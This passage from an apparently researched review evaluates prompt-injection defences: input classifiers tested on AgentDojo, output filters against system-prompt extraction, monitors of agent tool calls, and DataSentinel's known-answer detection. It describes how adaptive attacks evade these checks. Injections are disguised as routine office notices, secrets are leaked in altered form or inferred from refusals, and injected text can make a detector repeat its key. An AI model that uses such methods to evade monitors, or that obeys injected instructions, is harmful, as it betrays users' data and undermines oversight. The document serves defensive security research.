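Protect AI's detector performed worst. It halved the static ASR but also roughly halved the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed, so these figures suggest that it hardly distinguished attack text from ordinary tool outputs. Its ASR also covers fewer scenarios than the others, because Nasr and colleagues left out those in which no attack could have succeeded. In these scenarios, the attacker's goal was to steal a secret such as a code, but the detector mistook the secret itself for an attack and removed it.

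PIGuard blocked every static attack and withstood the adaptive search best. It was designed to avoid false alarms, but the agent lost as many tasks with it as with Protect AI's detector. Most of AgentDojo's harmless texts are emails, bills, web pages and chat messages, and many of them ask somebody to do something. Li and Liu's method teaches a detector to tolerate suspicious words, but not necessarily requests.

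With Prompt Guard 2, the agent completed only two fewer tasks, but the static ASR fell only from 30% to 26%. Meta reports that the filter prevented 81.2% of attacks, also on AgentDojo, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Meta tuned the threshold to a fixed loss of utility, and Nasr and colleagues may have used a different threshold. The choice of attack probably matters too, because Prompt Guard 2 flags only text that openly tells the model to discard its instructions, while AgentDojo's standard attack is written to look like a message from the user asking for an extra task to be done first.

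With the other three agent models, the pattern was much the same. Each cell gives utility, then adaptive ASR:

| Filter | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% / 75% | 57% / 100% | 73% / 96% |
| Protect AI | 42% / 81% | 29% / 94% | 34% / 94% |
| PIGuard | 54% / 49% | 31% / 61% | 38% / 64% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 77% / 75% | 58% / 99% | 68% / 95% |
| Model Armor | 61% / 56% | 51% / 82% | 58% / 82% |

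On every model, PIGuard reduced the adaptive ASR by 26 to 39 points and Model Armor reduced it by 10 to 19. These reductions are too consistent to dismiss as noise, even though the search ran only once per scenario. But both filters greatly reduced utility, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that they would still protect agents if operators raised the thresholds enough to make the false alarms acceptable. Prompt Guard 2, which already has an acceptable rate of false alarms, made almost no difference to the adaptive search. The apparent rise in ASR from 75% to 81% for GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI's detector may come from the scenarios Nasr and colleagues left out.

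Zhu and colleagues, who designed MELON, had already tested Protect AI's detector, which they call the DeBERTa detector, with a different agent model, GPT-4o. The detector raised a false alarm in 61.86% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, and utility fell from 80% to 38%. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to book a hotel if its rating was above 4. The detector flagged the hotel's reviews, which praised the rooms and staff and contained no instructions.

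A detector that stops so many runs will also stop many attacks by chance. Without a defence, four types of static attack succeeded in 16% of scenarios on average. Ending 62% of runs at random would have cut that rate to about 6%. The detector cut it to 2.6%, which is better than chance, but random stopping could account for most of the reduction.

Zhu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an input filter, asking it whether each tool output contained an injection. It raised no false alarms in the 97 tasks, and the average static ASR was 1.3%. A large model is evidently much better than a small classifier at telling a hotel review from an attack. But it is far slower and more expensive, and it may be vulnerable to injection itself because it is a language model that reads the attacker's text. Zhu and colleagues used only static attacks.

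### One task, many checks

The formula for repeated attack attempts also applies to repeated checks. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags each harmless tool output with probability f, that the errors are independent and that any alarm interrupts the task. The chance that a task with n outputs suffers at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 26% of tasks with 30 outputs (1 − 0.99³⁰). A coding agent that makes 100 tool calls per task would be interrupted in 63% of its tasks. To interrupt only 5% of tasks with 30 outputs, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.17% per output, roughly a sixth of the 1% rate at which Meta reports its classifier's recall.

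Long documents make this worse. A filter that reads 512 tokens at a time needs 20 checks to screen a 10,000-token web page. If it flags 1% of segments, it would flag 18% of such pages.

The same formula helps explain why PIGuard reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro by 47%. In Li and Liu's test, PIGuard wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary harmless texts. If the same rate applies to an agent that needs five tool outputs per task, 54% of its tasks will contain at least one false alarm.

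Treating false alarms as independent is a simplification, because they tend to cluster. A filter that wrongly flags one automated invoice will probably flag the next thirty from the same supplier. Clustering reduces the share of tasks with at least one alarm, but it concentrates the alarms on particular users. A computer security worker who receives newsletters about prompt injection may find the agent almost unusable, while a colleague never sees an alarm.

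Attacks are also rare, so even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. If 10,000 tool outputs include one injection, a filter with Meta's reported rates of 97.5% recall and 1% false positives will probably catch it, but will also flag about 100 harmless texts. Because about 99 in 100 alarms are false, an employee who reviews them may well start approving flagged texts without looking.

### Injections that read like office notices

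According to Nasr and colleagues, the adaptive search got past all four filters so often because many successful texts are not obviously harmful and show no clear intention to override the user's request. One of the texts that got past Protect AI's detector reads like a dull internal notice about record-keeping. It contains none of the words that give away a typical attack in a training set, and the requested action could be a normal part of somebody's job.

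A classifier could flag injections that resemble office notices only by also flagging many real notices. Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because the classifier gives both kinds of text similar scores. If an attacker can write an injection that is indistinguishable from a harmless request, no classifier that sees only the text can separate them, however large its training set.

Whether a passage is an attack often depends on context outside its text. An email asking the reader to forward a file is harmless if the user told the agent to deal with the requests in the inbox, but an attack if the user asked only for a summary. Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard score a passage on its own, without the user's request. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) address part of this problem by training a classifier on examples that take account of the application's context.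 They report far fewer false positives and false negatives on their own context-aware datasets, and good results on outside benchmarks.

Adding more filters of the same kind does not seem to help much either. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Text that gets past one classifier by resembling an ordinary notice is likely to get past another trained on similar data.

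### Higher success rates with a filter

Filters appeared to do much worse in the public contest, where the success rate per submission on the same scenario was often higher with a filter than without one. In a chat scenario with Prompt Guard 2, the rate was higher on five of the six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.5% to 8.9% on Grok 4. In a travel scenario with Protect AI's detector, it was higher on four of six models, rising from 12.8% to 32.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning. On the other two, both versions of GPT-5, it was 0.0% with and without the filter.

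A filter probably did not cause this, because an input filter can stop a run or remove a passage but adds nothing that would make the agent more likely to obey an attacker. A better explanation is who submitted what, and how often.

As with Spotlighting, the two versions of a scenario could attract different people and different amounts of effort. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest text in each challenge won $200. Participants who found a working text therefore had good reason to submit shorter versions, many of which would also work. A few persistent participants could raise the success rate considerably this way. Participants may also have reused a text that had worked on the other version of the scenario.

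The contest shows that people can get past these filters. Nasr and colleagues collected at least 123 successful injections against detectors even under the strictest setting. But measuring how much a filter helps would require randomly assigning participants to the two versions and comparing how many succeed within the same number of attempts.

### What a cheap filter can still do

Meta responded to this sort of criticism before the 2025 test, in the 2024 card for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*. Meta concedes there that attackers can adapt but argues that less motivated ones usually use common techniques that are easy to detect. An attack must also get past both the classifier and the agent's own model, which narrows the range of texts that work.

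The evidence partly supports the argument. PIGuard reduced the static ASR from 30% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 35% to 1% with Llama 3.3 70B. It also raised the median number of queries the adaptive search needed for its first success from 13 to 46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program can easily make 46 queries, but an outsider who sends a single email can't. The other three filters did much less against AgentDojo's standard text, so whether the argument holds depends on which filter an operator installs and which common techniques it covers.

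These classifiers are fast enough that an operator can check every tool output without the user noticing a delay. Li and Liu measured about 15 milliseconds per text for PIGuard, and Meta gives 19 milliseconds for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 on a data-centre chip. The main drawback is that tasks are lost when the filter interrupts the agent. The operator can avoid this by having the filter only record alarms. Meta also recommends using Prompt Guard this way, to spot repeat attackers and patterns of misuse.

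Another option is to delete the suspicious passage. *PISmith* (2026), which tests defences with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, includes two such designs among its seven targets. PromptArmor uses an outside language model to find and delete injected text, and DataFilter deletes whatever it classifies as potentially malicious. After a false alarm, however, the agent may lack text it needs to finish its task.

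The 2026 re-test on Qwen3-4B did not overturn PIGuard's 2025 results. An operator who faces mostly copied attack texts can reasonably expect a filter like PIGuard to stop many of them, if users will tolerate the false alarms.

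## Output filters that block a reply containing protected text

An operator who knows exactly which strings must never reach a user can check each reply for them with ordinary code. These strings usually come from the system prompt, which sometimes contains passwords or access tokens and which users can often get a model to repeat. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, who found that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable.

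*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a typical rule. If s is the system prompt and r is the model's reply, the filter replaces r with a fixed refusal when

- the whole of s occurs in r, or
- any passage of s longer than a chosen length L occurs in r.

If L is small, the filter also blocks harmless replies that share a common phrase with the prompt. Setting L high lets short fragments through, so a short password needs its own entry.

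### Nine configurations and 500 rounds

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared this kind of filter with the usual alternatives. The researchers, from the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, put three secrets into a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The prompt also contained five routine instructions and a name for the bot. The attacker was a second program that could only send messages and read the replies, so these were direct injections.

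The attacker made ten attempts per round, each a single message. After each round, it kept the five highest-scoring attempts and had a language model rewrite them based on the replies. It also tried strategies it had rarely or never used. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's safety filters turned off.

A simple program scored each reply from 0 to 1. It added 0.30 for each secret that appeared word for word, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The extended runs stopped after 500 rounds or at a score of 0.9, which normally meant that all three secrets had appeared.

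| Configuration | What it does | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 9 |
| Input sanitisation | Blocks known attack patterns, then screens the message with a language model | 39 |
| Security directives | Adds rules against revealing credentials to the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters | Puts the user's message between tags that mark it as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Tells the model to rank the system prompt above the user's message | 247 |
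| Sandwich defence | Puts security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Blocks replies that contain strings from the system prompt | Never |
| All defences combined | | Never |
| All except the output filter | | Never (highest score 0.10) |

Defences that failed usually did so suddenly, after long periods of near-zero scores. In the first 25 rounds, the sandwich defence leaked in 0.4% of attempts, with a top score of 0.05. By round 277, the top score was 0.95. Deep and colleagues warn that testing a defence for fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can make it look much better than it is. The exact order of the failures is less informative, since defences that failed after 39 and 49 rounds could easily fail in the opposite order in a second run.

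The team then ran the output filter and the full combination three times each and found no leaks. Each run had 500 rounds and 5,000 attacks, so the six runs make 30,000 attacks. The paper gives the total as 15,000, which may be the figure for each configuration.

Without the output filter, the full combination of defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. None of the 23 replies contained a secret word for word, since the highest score was 0.10 and a single secret would have scored 0.30. The other defences together had kept the secrets out of the replies for 500 rounds, and the filter's measurable contribution was to stop fragments such as the bot's name or a few instructions. Stacking therefore worked better than the paper's headline suggests. The paper also states that the attacker achieved complete disclosure against all nine configurations, but its own results contradict this for at least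 three.

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their default safety settings on and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disclosed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also disclosed all three, but took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, 0.90. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defender. The team did not test the output filter on GPT-5.4 or Claude.

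### What counted as a leak

The filter and the scoring program both look for strings from the system prompt. If the filter blocks every string that the scoring program counts, the leak rate must be zero, however good the attacker is. The 15,000 attacks therefore confirm that the code worked as intended, but they don't measure how often the attacker learned a secret in some other form.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge most of this under future work. They write that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrases and indirect disclosure, and that encoded replies can evade them. They suggest adding a second check that judges meaning, placed where the user can't influence it, but concede that it could not be fully deterministic. The abstract and conclusion describe the filter as the only defence that held and don't mention these gaps.

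The scoring also weakened the attacker. The attacker used scores to choose which attempts to develop, and every attempt against the output filter scored zero. It could still study the pattern of refusals, but an attempt that produced a disguised secret would also have scored zero. The 500 rounds of search were therefore directed at the kind of disclosure that the filter was built to stop.

The paper reports that, against some of the other defences, the attacker extracted information by observing how the model's refusals changed with the question. The scoring could not have detected this kind of disclosure because the model never printed a secret.

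In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) also search for exact markers. They treat a match as proof of a leak, but do not treat the absence of a match as proof of safety. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) improves on this scoring by having GPT-4.1 decode encoded replies before they are compared with the system prompt.

Swept AI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for testing AI systems. The abstract recommends that only trusted staff use sensitive AI systems until tools like Swept AI have verified the systems' defences. This is a reason to want an independent repeat with stricter scoring, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

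### Secrets in altered form

Earlier studies measured what gets past a filter of this kind, although Deep and colleagues write that nobody had previously tested output filtering under adaptive pressure. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) used a filter that returned an empty reply whenever five consecutive words matched the system prompt. Their ordinary attack recovered most prompts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without the filter, which reduced its success rate to 0%.

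They then changed the attack so that the model would give its prompt in an altered form, and counted an attempt as successful if they could reconstruct at least 90% of the prompt. The filter still stopped nearly every attempt on Alpaca-7B, the smallest of the three models tested. The attack recovered 24% to 46% of prompts on Vicuna-33B, depending on the collection they came from, and 68% to 80% on Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest model. Zhang and colleagues expect such filters to become less effective as models improve, because a model has to be fairly capable to follow an instruction to disguise its output. All three models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones have had more training in refusing such requests.

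*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) found a similar gap when the protected text was medical documents that the model could consult. An output filter cut word-for-word extraction from 97.0% to 0.0%, but cut paraphrased extraction only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

The largest body of evidence comes from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Lakera, another company that sells AI security products, owns the game. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised version for five weeks in late 2024 and collected about 280,000 prompts from 15,448 players. To win a level, a player had to type the password into a separate box, so the game counted every successful disclosure, whatever form it took.

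One level combined a short instruction to keep the password secret with a substring check that blocked any reply containing the password. On the general-purpose chatbot, players still got the password in 34% to 57% of sessions, depending on the model. The difference in scoring probably accounts for much of the gap between these rates and zero. The two tests also differ in that Gandalf's players were human, its models were older, and the game told players that the chatbot checked its replies.

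### The cost to legitimate users

Deep and colleagues did not measure how their filter affected ordinary users. It might block answers to simple questions, such as what the chatbot's name is or what a policy says, because the system prompt contains the name and quotes the policy.

Pfister and colleagues built their study around this trade-off. They score a defence D by a weighted average,

V(D) = (1 − λ)·Q(D) + λ·R(D)

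where Q measures security, R measures usability and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the developer gives to usability. For Q they use the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed in a whole session of attempts. For R they use the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Blocking every message would give a perfect Q and an R of zero.

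To estimate false positives, they sent the chatbot 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones. The borderline prompts were harmless but deliberately close to an attack, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. Each cell gives the result with the secrecy instruction alone, then with the substring check added:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker failure rate | 21% / 52% | 38% / 66% | 20% / 43% |
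| Average attempts by a successful attacker | 4.3 / 21.1 | 7.1 / 22.3 | 4.7 / 16.4 |
| False positive rate, ordinary prompts | 3.2% / 8.7% | 0.0% / 2.4% | 0.3% / 3.4% |
| False positive rate, borderline prompts | 6.0% / 28.0% | 0.0% / 23.7% | 1.8% / 26.3% |

If a developer using GPT-4o-mini weights security and usability equally (λ = 0.5), the check raises V from 0.69 to 0.82 with ordinary users, but only from 0.69 to 0.71 with borderline users. With borderline users, the developer does better without the check once λ exceeds about 0.54. A company whose customers often ask about passwords could therefore reasonably reject a check that suits a recipe site.

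The check also blocked any message in which the user typed "password" or "secret", and Pfister and colleagues attribute the extra false positives on ordinary prompts to this crude input rule. These figures therefore make the check look worse than a pure output filter on false positives. They also understate its security, because players reached the check only after beating the level with the instruction alone, so it faced stronger attackers.

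A pure output filter can also block harmless replies when the secret is an ordinary word. With only the secrecy instruction in place, the password appeared by coincidence in 0.8% to 3.8% of replies to harmless prompts. One password was "impeccable", which GPT-4 and the other models might use to describe a band. A long random token like those in the Swept AI test would almost never appear by chance.

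### What an attacker learns from a block

In Pfister and colleagues' model of an attack, the attacker learns from every reply, including refusals. A visible block by an output filter can be more informative than a refusal by the model, because it means the model has probably already produced the protected text and the attacker only needs it in a form the filter doesn't detect. In Gandalf, the output filter displayed a fixed refusal message, so players could often distinguish its blocks from the model's own refusals. The attacker in the Swept AI test used blocks by input checks in a similar way, comparing wordings that triggered a block with wordings that did not.

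A filter can even leak a secret that the model doesn't know. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examined filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Whenever such a filter intervenes, it reveals that the suppressed text is on its list. The researchers added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to a filter's list without training the model on them, then recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter's behaviour, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. Few services would let one user send that many queries unnoticed, but the experiment shows that an exact-match filter reveals information about the secret each time it acts.

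An operator can hide blocks so that attackers learn less from them. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024) describes a contest in which a filter could replace the secret with another random string of the same length, so the attacker couldn't immediately tell whether the answer was real. But a legitimate user whose reply sets off the filter gets false information without warning.

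Blocks are also useful to the operator because a user who triggers several in a row is probably attacking. Pfister and colleagues simulated a rule that ended a session after three blocks, using sessions in which the attacker's final prompt had escaped every defence. With all the defences combined, the rule would have stopped 75% of these attackers before they reached that prompt. It would also lock out some legitimate users, especially those with borderline questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a subtler version, AdvGuard, which looks for signs of gradual extraction in the user's queries without inspecting the replies. In every setting tested, two adaptive attacks recovered text that was less similar to the real system prompt against AdvGuard than against a filter-based defence.

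Agents, too, receive refusals when a monitor rejects one of their tool calls, and an attacker might use an injected instruction to exploit what the refusal reveals. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that records each rejected call and blocks later calls that depend on the rejection.

### Checking an agent's actions

The Swept AI test measured whether a chatbot printed certain text, but an agent can do harm without printing anything. In the earlier inbox example, a filter on the final reply would pass an accurate summary even if the agent had already forwarded the file. A check on the forwarding call has to examine the recipient, the file and where both values came from.

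Output filters also need to check links. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain private data. The site's owner can read that data in the server logs as soon as the agent opens the link or loads an image from it, even if the agent's reply never mentions the data. A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a very strict list produces so many warnings that users start to ignore them.

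OpenAI instead checks whether the exact web address is already public. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, keeps an index of public addresses. The agent can load an address automatically if it is in the index, since a public address is unlikely to contain one user's data. Otherwise the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI notes that this protects only against leaks through the address itself, and that the page could still contain misleading or harmful instructions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, also filters links.

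OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the broader approach as looking for a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In one case from 2025, the source was an email that read like a routine follow-up about restructuring, and the sink was a request that would send an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked in half of the tests. ChatGPT now checks for information from the conversation about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

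A fixed list of forbidden strings could not protect an agent that handles email. Deep and colleagues argue that output filtering works because the operator has a finite set of known secrets to look for. An operator can list three tokens in a system prompt, but almost any sentence in a mailbox might be confidential, and new ones arrive every hour. The list would also miss an address the attacker registered that morning. Whether a string is acceptable can also depend on the task, since an accountant's address is the correct recipient for a tax return but not for medical records. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a folder, don't send any text to anyone.

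Fixed rules can still catch a few clear cases. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* rejects any text argument longer than 10,000 characters, any file path that leads to stored login keys, and any tool that the agent has called more than 100 times in a session. These limits are the same for every task, so they stop only actions that would be suspicious in nearly all tasks.

For everything else, recent designs check where a value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted content. *ToolFence* (2026) checks sensitive arguments as well as the choice of tool. *PACE* (2026) decides just before a call takes effect, when the monitor can compare the proposed call with the user's request and the origin of the data. In the inbox example, either kind of check could reject the forwarding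 call because the address came from an email, not the user.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a monitor that tracks the origin of each tool-call argument, and lists two kinds of attack it doesn't cover. In one, the agent calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values. In the other, the recipient is correct but the harmful text is in the body of the message, which the user has allowed the agent to write freely.

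## Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

An output filter raises an alarm when a secret appears in a model's reply. In known-answer detection, the operator asks a second model to repeat a secret key, and the detector raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trace known-answer detection to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima. In *DataSentinel*, they tried to improve it by training the second model to be easy to hijack. Most of the published evidence on the method concerns their version.

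### The check step by step

The check involves two language models. The main model does the user's task, and the detector only tests texts.

1. The program draws a random key, for example seven letters.
2. It writes a detection instruction, which tells the detector to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the untrusted text and runs the detector.
4. If the output contains the key, the program passes the text on to the main model. If the key is missing, something in the text has probably diverted the detector, and the program flags the text.

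In symbols, g is the detector, s_d is the detection instruction with the key k in it, x is the untrusted text, and ‖ means that one text follows another. The rule is:

x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s_d ‖ x), and clean otherwise.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from a film review. Given only that sentence, the detector outputs the key and the program treats the text as clean. The injected version adds a request after the sentence to classify a different review as positive or negative. The detector then outputs "negative" instead of the key, so the program flags the text. The program checks the output only for the key and does not prompt the detector to judge whether the text is an attack.

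Guessing the key is impractical because seven capital letters allow 26⁷, or about 8 billion, combinations. But an ordinary model sometimes fails to repeat the key when the text is harmless (a false positive) and sometimes repeats it when the text contains an injection (a false negative).

### Why a robust model makes a poor detector

The false negatives depend heavily on which model is used as the detector. *BASIS* (2026) measured the AUC of plain known-answer detection with several small open models. It was 0.98 with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, 0.61 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 with Qwen3-8B, which is no better than guessing. The Qwen3 model repeated the key whether or not the text contained an injection. The check relies on the detector following the injection, so a model that rarely does so can't be used for it.

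This matters mainly if some texts that the detector resists still work against the main model. Liu and colleagues tested this by using the same hardened model in both roles, with an attack adapted to the check. They tried StruQ and SecAlign, two models trained to resist injections. With StruQ, 99% of the injected texts passed the check, and 5% of those made the main model do the attacker's task. With SecAlign, 95% passed and 4% of those succeeded.

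The other texts that passed also did harm. The main model's score on its legitimate task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign, so an injection can evidently spoil the user's work even when it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal.

### DataSentinel's training game

Liu and colleagues concluded that the detector should be as easy to hijack as possible. It has no tools and nobody acts on its output, so a hijacked detector does no damage by itself. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses DataSentinel as a baseline and describes it as "a deliberately vulnerable LLM".

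The training is a game between the detector and a simulated attacker. The attacker looks for injected texts that get past the current detector and still control the main model. The trainer then adjusts the detector so that those texts no longer pass. For one legitimate task and one injected task, the objective is:

min over g of { max over x_c of [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_c)) − α·ℓ(y_e, f(s_t ‖ x_c)) ] + β·ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_t)) }

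The trainer averages this over many pairs of tasks. The function ℓ is a loss that shrinks as a model becomes more likely to produce the desired output. The objective has three terms:

- **ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_c))** is small when the detector repeats the key k despite the injected text x_c. The attacker wants it small and the trainer wants it large.
- **ℓ(y_e, f(s_t ‖ x_c))** is small when the main model f, given the user's instruction s_t and the injected text, produces the attacker's desired output y_e. Without this term, the attacker could win with a text that has no effect on either model.
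- **ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_t))** is small when the detector repeats the key next to a clean text x_t. This term keeps false alarms down, because a detector that never repeated the key would catch every attack and be useless.

The weights α and β balance the terms. Liu and colleagues set both to 1 and found that a wide range of values worked.

Finding the exact solution is infeasible, so training alternates between the two players. In each round, the simulated attacker improves a short string that links the legitimate text to the injected task, and the trainer then updates the detector 500 times. Three rounds were enough. The training data were 500 examples of one task, summarising news text. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $0.90 to rent for that time.

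Liu and colleagues assume that only the key is secret from a real attacker. The attacker has the parameters of both models, the user's instruction and the wording of the detection instruction, and can rewrite all of the untrusted text. The simulated attacker used in training also has the key.

### Tests on seven text tasks

The tests covered seven tasks: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, detecting spam and summarising. Each served as both a legitimate task and an injected one, which gives 49 pairs. Each of seven general attacks was used to make 100 injected texts per pair, and each of two specialised attacks was used to make 100 per legitimate task, for a total of 35,700.

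None of these tasks involves an agent with tools. The main model returns a label or a short passage, and an attack succeeds when the model does the wrong text task.

The table compares the two forms of the check. Both detectors are based on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The false negative rates are for NeuralExec, the strongest of the automatically optimised attacks.

| Measure | Plain known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
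|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, by legitimate task | 1% to 10% | 0% to 1% |
| False negative rate, by injected task | 0% to 21% | 0% to 1% |

DataSentinel's false negative rate was at most 7% across all nine attacks. The paper compares this with 21% for the plain method, which understates DataSentinel's advantage because the 7% is the worst result for any single pair of tasks, while the 21% is an average over seven legitimate tasks.

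The known-answer format seems to matter as much as the training game. Liu and colleagues used the same game to train a detector that directly labels a text clean or contaminated, and it wrongly flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts, depending on the task. When they asked Mistral-7B without this training whether a text contained injected instructions, it flagged 89% to 100% of the clean ones.

Each check took about 1.6 seconds on an older workstation processor, while the main model's work took 15.3 seconds. A smaller detector took 0.7 seconds and was almost as accurate. With the larger detector, an agent that reads 100 tool outputs in one task would spend about 160 seconds on checks if the outputs were as short as the test texts.

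### The designers' own adaptive attacks

Liu and colleagues then attacked DataSentinel themselves. They wrote two attacks by hand and ran one automated attack with access to both models' parameters. The automated attack did not have access to the key, so they developed it using random substitute keys. The injected task was sentiment analysis in all three attacks.

DataSentinel caught every hand-written attack, while plain known-answer detection missed up to 35% of them for some legitimate tasks. The automated attack was harder to catch. The table gives the share of its texts that each detector passed as clean. The middle column shows a detector trained to be easy to hijack, but without the simulated attacker.

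| Legitimate task | Plain method | Trained without the game | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |

The middle column supports training the detector against an attacker. Making the detector easy to hijack did not reliably help on its own, and the false negative rate fell to a few per cent only after this adversarial training.

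The exception is the sentiment row, where the legitimate and injected tasks are of the same kind. Suppose an application judges whether hotel reviews are favourable, and an attacker wants an unfavourable review classified as favourable. The attacker can word the review to mislead the model without changing the task. Such a review contains no instruction, so nothing in it competes with the request to repeat the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, note that researchers in other areas of machine learning have also found such inputs very hard to detect, and leave the problem to future work.

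Liu and colleagues also expect harmless instructions to cause false positives. If a chatbot user pastes in a document with a note about how to handle it, the detector may follow the note and fail to repeat the secret key. They suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history.

### The key and the attacker's text share a prompt

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that further training can't solve the problem because it lies in the structure of the check. The detection instruction, the key and the untrusted text are all in the same prompt. The detector needs access to the key to repeat it, and DataSentinel's designers trained the detector to obey any instructions in the untrusted text. Those instructions can therefore influence what the detector does with the key, even though the attacker never learns the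 key.

The paper describes two ways for an injection to pass as clean. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detector disregards the injected instruction and repeats the key as the operator intended. Let ε₂ be the probability that it obeys the injected instruction. Obeying an ordinary injection produces some other output, so the key is missing and the false negative rate is just ε₁. But if obeying the injected instruction also leads the detector to output the key, the rate becomes

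ε₁ + ε₂

A detector that receives two instructions usually follows one or the other, so this sum can be close to 1. DataSentinel's training reduces ε₁ by increasing ε₂, which suits ordinary injections but gives no protection against a text of the second kind.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the argument on the detector that Liu and colleagues released. Their attacker knew the wording of the detection instruction but not the key, and had no access to the models' parameters. Across 500 random keys, the detector output the key while following the injected text in 94.8% of cases. The attack does not involve guessing the key, so a longer key would not have helped.

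They then used the same seven tasks, with 600 injected texts for each injected task. To get a full score, a text had to pass the detector and get the main model to do the injected task well. The last two columns give the average score with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the main model.

| Injected task | Texts detected | Score without the detector | Score with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
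| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Duplicate sentences | 11.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| Summarisation | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

The abstract reports only the extremes, a detection rate as low as 1.5% and attack success of up to 88%. The 88% is the highest result among 28 combinations of task and main model. Averaged over the seven tasks, attack success with the detector in place ranged from 39% with Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that variation reflects the models' ability at the tasks rather than their security, since a model that is bad at correcting grammar will also do it badly for an attacker.

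Summarisation was the only task where the detector caught a substantial share of the attacks, and it was also the task Liu and colleagues had used in training. The detector may therefore have learned to detect only injections that resemble its training examples.

Liu and colleagues had already tried a hand-written attack with a similar structure, using sentiment analysis as the injected task, and DataSentinel caught every instance. For the same injected task, Choudhary and colleagues' wording got past DataSentinel 94% of the time. A designer who sees one such attack fail has therefore learned only about that wording.

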